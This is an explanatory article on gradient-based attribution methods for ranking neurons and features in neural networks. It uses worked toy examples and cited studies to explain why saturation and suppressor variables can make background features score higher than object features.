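# Gradient attribution for selecting neurons, and why it can favour background over object features

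## Gradients, neurons and the data manifold

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for estimating which parts of an input, or which internal units of a neural network, matter to the network's output. They all measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part or unit. In image classification, researchers use the resulting scores to draw heatmaps over photographs and to choose internal units to inspect or edit. The scores take little compute to calculate, but high scores often fall on the background of a photograph when the class is a foreground object. Sometimes a high background score is correct because the classifier does depend on the background, but in other cases it is misleading.

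### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and returns one number per class, the class score. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write such a network as a nest of simple steps:

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

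The image $x$ is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. The function $\phi$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. The final layer omits $\phi$, and its outputs are the class scores.

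The layers between the pixels and the scores are hidden layers. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, and its activation is its value for a given image. What counts as one unit depends on the design of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel, or feature map. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) counts every element of that grid as a neuron. Work on choosing neurons more often treats the whole channel as one neuron, since a single filter produces it and responds to the same pattern at every position.

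A vision transformer divides an image into squares and represents each square with a vector, called a patch token, which successive layers refine. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses two vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Both take images of 224 by 224 pixels. SigLIP divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide, giving 196 patch tokens at each layer. DINOv2 has 257 tokens, one of which represents the whole image. Each coordinate of a token is a neuron, and every token in a layer has the same set of coordinates, much as a channel is present at every position.

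### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient of a class score $S_c$ with respect to a pixel $x_i$, written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is a slope. It gives the rise in the score per unit of increase in that pixel, for very small increases and with every other pixel held fixed. If the slope is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 lifts the score by about 0.03. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* traces the use of this quantity on images to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who approximated the score near a given image $x_0$ by a linear function:

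$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

Close to that image, then, the network behaves like a linear model with one coefficient per pixel.

The definition also applies to neurons, because the activations of a hidden layer are the input to the rest of the network. The gradient for channel $j$ at position $p$ is $\partial S_c / \partial A_j(p)$, where $A_j(p)$ is the activation there. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani et al., 2026) collects these gradients in a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel.

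A single backward pass through the network, starting at the class score, computes the gradients for all the pixels and neurons, so there is no need to change them one at a time. This works because the network is a chain of simple steps, and by the chain rule the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps. At each layer, the computation multiplies the gradients from the layer above by the layer's own derivatives to get the gradients for the layer below. A ReLU passes a gradient down unchanged where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a ReLU receives the inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first input is positive, so the 0.4 passes through and the other three gradients become zero.

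On its way to the pixels, this backward pass computes the gradient for every neuron in every layer, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough for a given image and class. Methods that test each channel directly need a separate run of the network for each channel. Score-CAM, for example, masks the image with each channel's activation in turn and records the score. It ran roughly eight times slower than gradient methods on the hardware Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used.

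A neuron's gradient may carry little information about the picture. A ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the channel's $N$ positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. If $w_j$ is the weight that connects channel $j$ to the class, the gradient at every position of that channel is $w_j / N$. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that at this layer the gradient is the same across all positions. For the raw class score, it is also the same for every image. A channel that responds to water and has a large weight for "duck" therefore gets a large gradient for that class whether or not the picture contains water.

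Räuker and colleagues observe that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the linear approximation behind them, and that they cannot directly establish causes. Switching a neuron off is a large change, so the gradient at the starting point may predict its effect badly.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Even a correct score for a neuron is hard to interpret if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. One common explanation is that networks store concepts as combinations of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ of one layer as a sum

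$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

where the $d_k$ are learned directions and the coefficients $z_k$ are mostly zero for any one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions. Each direction, with its coefficient, is an SAE feature, and an SAE usually has several times as many features as the layer has neurons. For gradient attribution the switch is easy: the SAE becomes one more layer of the network, and the backward pass returns a gradient for each $z_k$.

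Researchers often prefer SAE features to raw neurons because the images that activate one feature tend to have more in common. The 2025 paper scored the units of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by how alike their activating images were. The best raw neuron scored 0.01 at every layer tested, and the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. These scores cover only the best unit of each kind, so they do not describe a typical feature. When 71 participants judged which unit was more focused, their judgements agreed with the score 79% of the time.

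The advantage of SAE features over raw neurons depends on the architecture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used a gradient-based score to pick the six units that contributed most to a prediction. They generated an artificial image that excited those units and ran the classifier on it. For a vision transformer, the classifier assigned the original label to 11% of the images generated from raw neurons and 99% of those generated from SAE features. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, raw neurons did better, at 92% against 83%.

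SAE features also depend partly on the training run. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE. Li then ablated (removed) each feature from the encoder and compared the effect with that of ablating its partner. The two effects nearly matched for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the SAE, so a feature that scores highly in one SAE may have no functional equivalent in another.

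### The data manifold

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions. Almost every point in that space is an image that looks like television static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. That part is curved, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not a photograph, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes.

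The data manifold is the small part of the space that real data occupy. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space, just as a curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. From a photograph of a dog, a few directions lead to other plausible photographs, in which the dog turns its head or the light fades, but most directions only add static. A gradient can point in either kind of direction because its definition does not refer to the data.

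*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has between 25 and 40 dimensions. The idea that images lie on a single smooth surface is a simplification. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but cites experiments that support it. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that separate manifolds of different dimensions fit common image datasets better than a single manifold does. Either way, most directions in pixel space lead away from real images.

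Hidden activations also have a manifold. The network computes them from the image, so if photographs vary in only a few dozen ways, their activations cannot vary in many more. The exact number is difficult to measure because, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) shows, the usual estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and do not track the true dimension of hidden layers. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites experiments showing that leaving the manifold has practical effects. When researchers pushed language models' activations along the manifold, the models' choices shifted smoothly, while pushes off it could destroy their fluency.

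The manifold matters for any test that deletes something, because the altered input may no longer lie on it. For example, a photograph with a grey square over a dog's head is not an ordinary photograph. Wang and colleagues warn that if the class score falls, it is hard to tell whether it fell because the head is missing or because the altered image is unusual.

### Object location, model use and attribution

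A heatmap that highlights the background does not by itself show that the classifier has learned the wrong thing, because the heatmap is the output of a formula applied to the network and the image. An annotator can establish where the object is by drawing a box, but establishing what the classifier uses takes experiments on the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that annotations exist only for the object's location. The evidence inside the network need not coincide with the annotated region.

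*Saliency Maps* gives an example in which a network labelled a picture of a dog behind a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The plain pixel gradient marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that weights each channel by its average gradient, marked only the book. We can see where the dog is, but we don't know whether the book contributed to the label, so this example can't establish whether either map is right.

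A correct map can also look wrong. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so a faithful map for it would mark the snow. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that people may rate such a map poorly because they expect it to mark the object.

The opposite error is to treat a highlighted feature as proof that the network uses it. In a well-known experiment, an attribution map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many readers concluded that attribution reveals what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Feature salience* with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on pictures in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, others on pictures in which half of each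 class carried one, and others on pictures with no watermark. The first group did use the watermark. Their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on test pictures in which the watermark no longer indicated the class.

Across five attribution methods, pixels under the watermark received about twice the average importance in all three groups. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread in training explained at most 3% of the variation. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, the networks classified equally well, but for two of the methods the importance of the watermark now fell when it was present. The study covers only one kind of mark and simple two-class tasks. It did not test the plain gradient, though one of the five methods was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path.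 It is still strong evidence that a bright region on a map does not establish that the network relies on that region to predict the class.

Heatmaps mark the background often enough to matter. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divided the share of a heatmap's weight inside the object's box by the share of the image the box covers, so a uniform map scores 1. On everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, Grad-CAM scored 1.53. For a box covering 30% of the picture, that would leave about 54% of the weight outside it. The maximum possible score is lower for larger boxes, at 2 for a box that fills half the picture, and objects in this collection tend to be large.

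The same pattern appears among neurons. *DiG-IN* (2023), a paper on visualising classifiers, cites earlier findings that the neurons with the most impact on a decision often respond to the background instead of the class object. If their impact is real, the classifier itself relies on the background, and a better scoring formula would still rank these neurons highly.

The system that picked six units per prediction also turns its artificial images into phrases by comparing them with text in CLIP. For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, it returned phrases about birdseed and feeding on the ground. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) attributes such errors to the artificial images and the comparison with CLIP, not to the gradient scores that selected the units. The paper's replacement method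 ranks candidate phrases by the gradient of the class score along a direction associated with each phrase. For the same photograph, it returned "orange mottled plumage".

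## How gradient scores rank pixels and neurons

Several rules turn the gradients from a backward pass into importance scores, and they can put different neurons at the top of the list. A made-up network with three neurons is enough to show this. Suppose that its class score is

$$F = \min(a, 1) + 0.1\,b + 0.5\,c$$

Neuron $a$ responds to the object, $b$ responds to the background, and $c$ responds to a pattern that this picture does not contain. Their activations are $a = 3$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the score is $1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1$. The term $\min(a, 1)$ caps the object's contribution to the score at 1. A ReLU network can compute this cap as $\min(a, 1) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, where a later neuron switches on once $a$ passes 1 and subtracts the excess.

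Ablation gives a baseline ranking for comparing the others. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 0.1. Setting $c$ to zero changes nothing, because $c$ is already zero. By this test, the object neuron matters ten times as much as the background neuron. But ablation takes one run per neuron, and a layer may have thousands of neurons.

### The raw gradient

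The simplest gradient score is the slope itself, $\partial F / \partial A_j$ for a neuron with activation $A_j$. At $a = 3$ the class score is flat in $a$, so the object neuron gets 0. The background neuron gets 0.1 and the inactive neuron 0.5. The raw gradient therefore ranks the inactive neuron, $c$, highest, even though it contributed nothing to this picture's score.

The gradient is still correct, because a small increase in $c$ would raise the class score faster than an equal increase in either of the other neurons. The raw gradient measures how fast the score would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly, not how much the neuron contributed to the current score. An inactive neuron can have a large gradient because its ReLU blocks the gradient only after it has reached the neuron's output. The gradient therefore reaches $c$ but goes no further towards the pixels.

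In a convolutional network each channel has one gradient per position, so the rule needs a way to combine them. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, take the average over the channel's $N$ positions:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_j(p)}$$

A channel's gradient, averaged over all positions in the image, is proportional to how much the class score would rise if the channel's activation increased by the same tiny amount everywhere. One backward pass gives this average for every channel, and Grad-CAM uses the averages as its weights.

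Selvaraju and colleagues checked how much these averages vary between images by computing them for 10,000 images at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they had trained on photographs of animals. Channel rankings were similar for two images of the same species, with an average rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 means identical order. Between different species, the correlation was 0.076.

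That stability suited their purpose. They wanted to link channels to descriptions of a class, such as a woodpecker's red crown, and then build classifiers for species the network had never seen. The picture made so little difference that they computed the averages for a new class from random photographs. Stability is a drawback when explaining a single prediction, because the water channel gets a large gradient for "duck" even in a picture without water.

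### Gradient times activation

Multiplying the slope by the activation removes inactive neurons from the list:

$$A_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_j}$$

The product of a neuron's activation and its gradient estimates how far the class score would fall if the activation went to zero and the gradient stayed constant along the way. The score for a whole channel is usually the sum of this product over positions, so only positions where the channel is active count. Computing it still takes one forward and one backward pass.

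The background neuron scores 0.1, and this estimate is exact because the neuron's term is linear. The inactive neuron scores $0 \times 0.5 = 0$. The object neuron also scores zero ($3 \times 0 = 0$), although it contributes almost all of the class score. Gradient times activation therefore ranks the background neuron, $b$, highest.

The rule fails on $a$ because it uses only the slope at 3, while all the change happens between 0 and 1. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, who study image classifiers with methods from neuroscience, note in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) that the rule's scores are also prone to noisy fluctuations because it relies on the gradient at a single point.

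### Saturation

Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it depends on how much evidence there is for the object. If the object were fainter, so that $a = 0.5$, the slope of $a$ would be 1 and gradient times activation would give it a score of 0.5, well above the background's. Once $a$ passes 1, its slope falls to 0 while the background neuron's slope stays at 0.1, so the background is more likely to rank first when the object is clearer.

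Saturation favours the background only if the evidence for the object levels off separately, before the network adds it to the rest. If the network instead capped the whole class score, computing $\min(a + 0.1b + 0.5c,\, 1)$, all three slopes would be zero at these activations and no neuron would rank first. A two-class classifier often converts the difference between its class scores into a probability with a smooth S-shaped curve. Near a probability of 1, that curve shrinks every slope by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

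Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier, on a photograph that it labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. They scored each pixel by adding the absolute gradients for its red, green and blue values. Most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it.

To test whether the network was using those areas, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked them out and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they recomputed the gradients on the altered image, most of the high scores still fell outside the camera. In this photograph, the gradient had given high scores to pixels that the network did not need for its prediction. The researchers also saw gradients fail to highlight the relevant pixels in other photographs, but they did not count how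 often.

They then looked for saturation by scaling the pixel values of 30 random photographs from zero (a black image) to full brightness. The probability of the predicted class levelled off for every photograph, usually at about 20% of full brightness. The class scores from which the network computes the probabilities also levelled off, as did the activations of hidden layers, so the final conversion to probabilities was not the only cause.

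In the camera photograph, the high gradients fell on the camera at low brightness. As the image brightened, the region above the camera gained importance, but by then the gradients were close to zero overall. The three-neuron network would produce the same pattern. The object's features affect the output mostly at low brightness, and the largest gradients left at full brightness belong to features that matter little.

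The measurements on hidden layers track each layer as a whole, so they do not show that object neurons saturate more than background neurons. The evidence for a difference between object and background comes from the photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues also suggested that important features saturate only after the network has learned them well. If so, training a better classifier will not fix the problem.

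### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed was to collect gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the input. Applied to the activations of a hidden layer, the score for neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (z_j - z'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(z' + t\,(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_j}\, dt$$

$z$ holds the layer's activations for the image, $z'$ holds the baseline activations (often all zeros), and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average slope between the baseline and the image. For pixels the formula is the same, but $z$ is the image itself and $z'$ is usually a black image.

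In the three-neuron network, $a$ rises from 0 to 3 along the path. The output's slope with respect to $a$ is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 1/3 and the score is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. The background neuron gets 0.1 and the inactive neuron gets 0. Integrated gradients therefore rank $a$ first, as ablation does.

The three scores add up to 1.1, the full class score. In general, integrated gradients sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so a score can be read as a share of the output. This also lets Melander and colleagues sum a channel's scores over all its positions and treat the total as the channel's net effect.

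A computer approximates the integral by running the network at points along the path. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass, and using too few can make the approximation inaccurate when the activation has a sharp ceiling. With ten evenly spaced points, three fall where the slope of $a$ is still 1, and the score is 0.9. With 100 points, it is 0.99. Melander and colleagues use 10 steps, and Yamauchi and colleagues use 100.

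On photographs, integrated gradients move the scores towards the object. Sundararajan and colleagues took 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects and measured the share of the pixel scores inside the boxes. Integrated gradients gave a larger share than the plain gradient for 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They had chosen images in which the box covered less than two thirds of the picture and blacking out the box greatly reduced the class probability, so the result applies to pictures in which the network needs the object. For a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients also marked the leaf, which may be a real clue for the classifier.

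#### Agreement with ablation

Integrated gradients and ablation agree in the example because $F$ is a sum of separate terms. They can differ when neurons are interchangeable. Suppose the class score is $\min(a + d,\, 1)$, where $a$ and $d$ are the activations of two object neurons and $a = d = 1$. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the score at 1. Integrated gradients give each neuron 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues counted this in favour of their method, since single ablations can make redundant evidence look worthless. Someone who wants to know what switching off one neuron will do would prefer ablation.

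Integrated gradients matches ablation exactly if only neuron $j$ moves along the path and the others keep their activations, because the integral then equals the change in output from replacing that neuron's value. But this needs a separate path for every neuron, so it takes more compute than ablation. Yamauchi and colleagues instead scale all the neurons in a layer together, so the same 100 steps cover the whole layer. They score SAE features in the same way.

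#### Versions for hidden layers

The original method covered only inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units with a score called conductance. It moves the pixels from the baseline to the image and counts the part of each pixel's attribution that flows through the chosen neuron. Writing $x_i$ for the pixels, $x'_i$ for their baseline values and $y$ for the neuron's activation, the score is

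$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Computing this directly was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer, taken along the path the activations follow as the pixels change. Ordinary gradient code can compute it in this form.

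*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conductance from two similar scores. The first also moves the inputs but multiplies the neuron's average gradient by its total change in activation, which matches conductance only if the neuron changes at a steady rate. The second is the hidden-layer formula above, which treats the activations as the input. Papers often call all three integrated gradients, but the choice of path and baseline can change which neurons rank highest.

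#### A single-pass alternative

Arora and colleagues also use RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step. Many of these steps multiply a value by a factor that itself depends on the value. RelP treats that factor as a constant, fixed at its current size. Where two signals multiply each other, it also halves the gradient so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's score is its activation, or the change in its activation between two inputs, multiplied by the resulting gradient.

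The same treatment would give the object neuron in the example a nonzero score without needing a path. At $a = 3$, the ceiling reduces 3 to 1, which is equivalent to multiplying by 1/3. With that factor frozen, the slope is 1/3 instead of 0, and the score is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. But the modified gradient is no longer the slope of the real network, so only an experiment on the real network can show whether the neurons it selects matter.

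### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models often compare two inputs rather than comparing one input with zero. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with its value from another prompt, and measure the effect on the output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". The output measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

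Each patch takes its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all of them at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta}_j = (A'_j - A_j) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial A_j}$$

The gradient is computed on the input that receives the patch. $A_j$ is the activation on that input, and $A'_j$ is the activation on the other input. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The language model GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which move information between words. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position in a prompt of 100 word pieces would take 120,000 forward passes, and that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster. The speedup is even larger for single neurons, because there are many more of them.

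*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains the two factors with a grammar task. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The activation of a neuron that responds to plural subjects will differ between the two phrases, but so may the activations of many neurons that don't affect the verb. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each neuron's activation, so a neuron scores highly only if its activation changes and that change affects the output.

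If the second input sets every activation to zero, attribution patching reduces to gradient times activation with the sign reversed. It therefore has the same problem with saturation, and its result depends on which input the gradient is computed at. For example, a second photograph might have the same background but no object, so that $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. Patching its value of $a$ into the original photograph would lower the class score by 1, but attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero at the original photograph.

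When we patch in the other direction, from the original into the photograph without the object, the slope of $a$ is 1 and the estimate is $3 \times 1 = 3$. This is three times the true effect of 1, but it ranks the object neuron first. Nanda takes the gradient in this direction, on the input that lacks the key information, and argues that missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. The background neuron scores zero in both directions because its activation does not change. Using two inputs with the same background therefore avoids selecting background neurons, but with photographs this requires editing the object out convincingly.

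| Rule | What the score estimates | Passes through the network | $a$ (object) | $b$ | $c$ (inactive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Rise in the class score per small rise in the neuron | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times activation | Fall if the neuron went to zero at a constant slope | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching into the original | Change if the neuron took its value from the other picture at a constant slope | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
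| Attribution patching into the picture without the object | The same, in the other direction | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | The neuron's share of the score as the whole layer rises from zero | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero | Measured fall when this neuron alone goes to zero | 1 forward per neuron, plus 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

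These errors occur in real models. Nanda found the estimates decent for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, and poor for large ones, such as the running total that passes from layer to layer. *AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components: when attention has saturated, and when large positive and negative effects cancel each other in the gradient.

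Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to curvature, meaning the way the slope changes as the activation moves. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the leading part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta$$

A neuron's own activation function is not enough to judge whether its gradient score is reliable, because most of the error comes from what later layers do with the change in activation. In the three model families compared, the curvature of the output, measured through the rest of the network, was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

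Zhang and Wang divide the size of this error term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The object neuron in the example shows a limit of this approach, because at $a = 3$ both the slope and the curvature are zero, so nothing measured at that point reveals the ceiling further down. Their error bound assumes the output changes smoothly, but $\min(a, 1)$ has a sharp corner.

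### From scores to a list of neurons

Once neurons have been scored, producing a list of the top ones requires several more decisions. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe a ranked list as one of the main goals of neuron analysis. They point out that ablation cannot easily find neurons that work as a group, because the number of combinations to test grows too fast. Attribution methods scale better, but they show only that a neuron matters to a prediction, not what it responds to.

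For a single image, Yamauchi and colleagues compute integrated gradients from a zero baseline and keep the six neurons with the highest scores. To describe a behaviour across many inputs, researchers combine the scores before selecting neurons. Arora and colleagues average each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages. Han and colleagues sum the scores at the last position of each prompt over all the examples of a task.

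The cutoff is largely a matter of choice. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, which leaves 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. For single prompts, Arora and colleagues keep each neuron whose score is at least 0.5% of the output they are explaining. This left 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The sign of the score also matters, because a very active neuron can have a negative score, which means it counts against the class. Melander and colleagues scored the channels of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images and separated the positive and negative contributions at different positions. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, so adding up the positions can give a small total for a channel that has strong effects in both directions. This link was weaker in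 later layers.

Averaging scores over many images can reduce the harm from saturation, but only if enough of the images show the object faintly. Suppose that $a = 3$ in most photographs and $a = 0.5$ in the fraction $q$ where the object is faint, with $b = 1$ throughout. Gradient times activation gives the object neuron 0 in the clear photographs and 0.5 in the faint ones, an average of $0.5q$. The background neuron averages 0.1. The object neuron therefore ranks first only if more than one photograph in five is faint, which may not be true of photograph collections with well-lit, centred objects.

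Systematic errors also remain after averaging. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in language models. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component tended to have a similar error from one prompt to the next. The errors that remained after averaging over many prompts mostly had the same sign. More data therefore makes a ranking based on these averages more stable but not more accurate.

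#### Rules in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly selects neurons with integrated gradients or attribution patching. For image classifiers, Yamauchi and colleagues used integrated gradients in 2025. In 2026, Melander and colleagues also tried gradient times activation but used integrated gradients as their standard method. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies integrated gradients to language models and cites saturation as a reason to avoid the plain gradient. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies integrated gradients to models that rank search results.

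Attribution patching is the less compute-intensive option for large language models. Han and colleagues used it in August 2026 on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, where running many steps for each of their 46 tasks would have taken far more compute. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the starting point for individual neurons in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues moved from integrated gradients with ten backward passes to RelP with one. All of these rules multiply a gradient by an activation or by a change in one, so a neuron that stays at its baseline value scores zero even if its gradient is large.

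Several of these groups also ran interventions on the neurons they had selected. Nanda recommends doing this routinely, using attribution patching for a quick search and exact patching to check the top results. Checking only the selected neurons exposes those that scored too high but misses any that scored too low. In the three-neuron network, a researcher who used gradient times activation and tested only the top-ranked neuron would confirm the background neuron's effect of 0.1 and never test the object neuron.

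## Why uninformative background receives large gradients

Saturation explains why object neurons get low scores, but not why a background neuron has any slope at all. The background neuron in the three-neuron network had a slope of 0.1 only because the made-up formula included one. In a trained network, the slopes come from the training data. A background neuron can have a large slope because the background predicts the class, as snow does for huskies. But background that carries no information about the class can also receive a large gradient, even in a classifier that works well. This happens when the background helps the network cancel noise in the object's pixels, or when some other images have the object where this one has background.

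### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that carries no class information but helps a model cancel noise in inputs that do. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lighting in a photograph. If every class appears in every kind of light, the brightness of the background doesn't indicate the class. A network can still use it to correct the brightness of the object, which makes the object easier to recognise.

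Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through the smallest possible case, an image of two pixels. The class $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the pixels are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

Pixel 1 is the object and pixel 2 is the background. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Pixel 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that used only pixel 2 would be right half the time.

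Pixel 2 becomes useful when the two noise terms are correlated, because the best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $\eta_2$ is then $(c s_1/s_2)\,\eta_2$. Subtracting this estimate from pixel 1 gives

$$f(x) = x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\, x_2 = z + \left(\eta_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,\eta_2\right)$$

The bracket contains only the noise that cannot be predicted from the background. Its standard deviation is $s_1\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is less than $s_1$ whenever $c$ is not zero. The best weights are therefore proportional to $(1,\, -c s_1/s_2)$. Wilming and colleagues get the same weights from $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the general formula for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and a shared noise covariance $\Sigma$. No classifier, linear or not, is more accurate on these data than the one with these weights.

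Suppose $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.5$. The background pixel then gets a weight of $-0.8 \times 1 / 0.5 = -1.6$. Using this pixel cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so it is $(1, -1.6)$ for every image. A heatmap of absolute gradients would show the background as more important than the object.

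A fainter background gets a larger weight because the classifier has to amplify it to match the noise in the object. In another example from the paper, the correlation is −0.8 and the background's variance is only 0.15. With the weights scaled to unit length, the object pixel has a weight of 0.42 and the background pixel has a weight of 0.90.

Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value removes this dependence on $s_2$, but the background still gets a score. In the example with a weight of −1.6, the product for pixel 2 has a typical size of 0.8, compared with 1.4 for pixel 1. The background has the larger product in roughly a quarter of images. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same products.

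Ablation also keeps the background on the list, because setting pixel 2 to zero lowers the accuracy from 95% back to 84%. Wilming and colleagues derived non-zero scores for the suppressor under deletion and shuffling tests, and under LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that use only the classifier's outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs by averaging over combinations of them.

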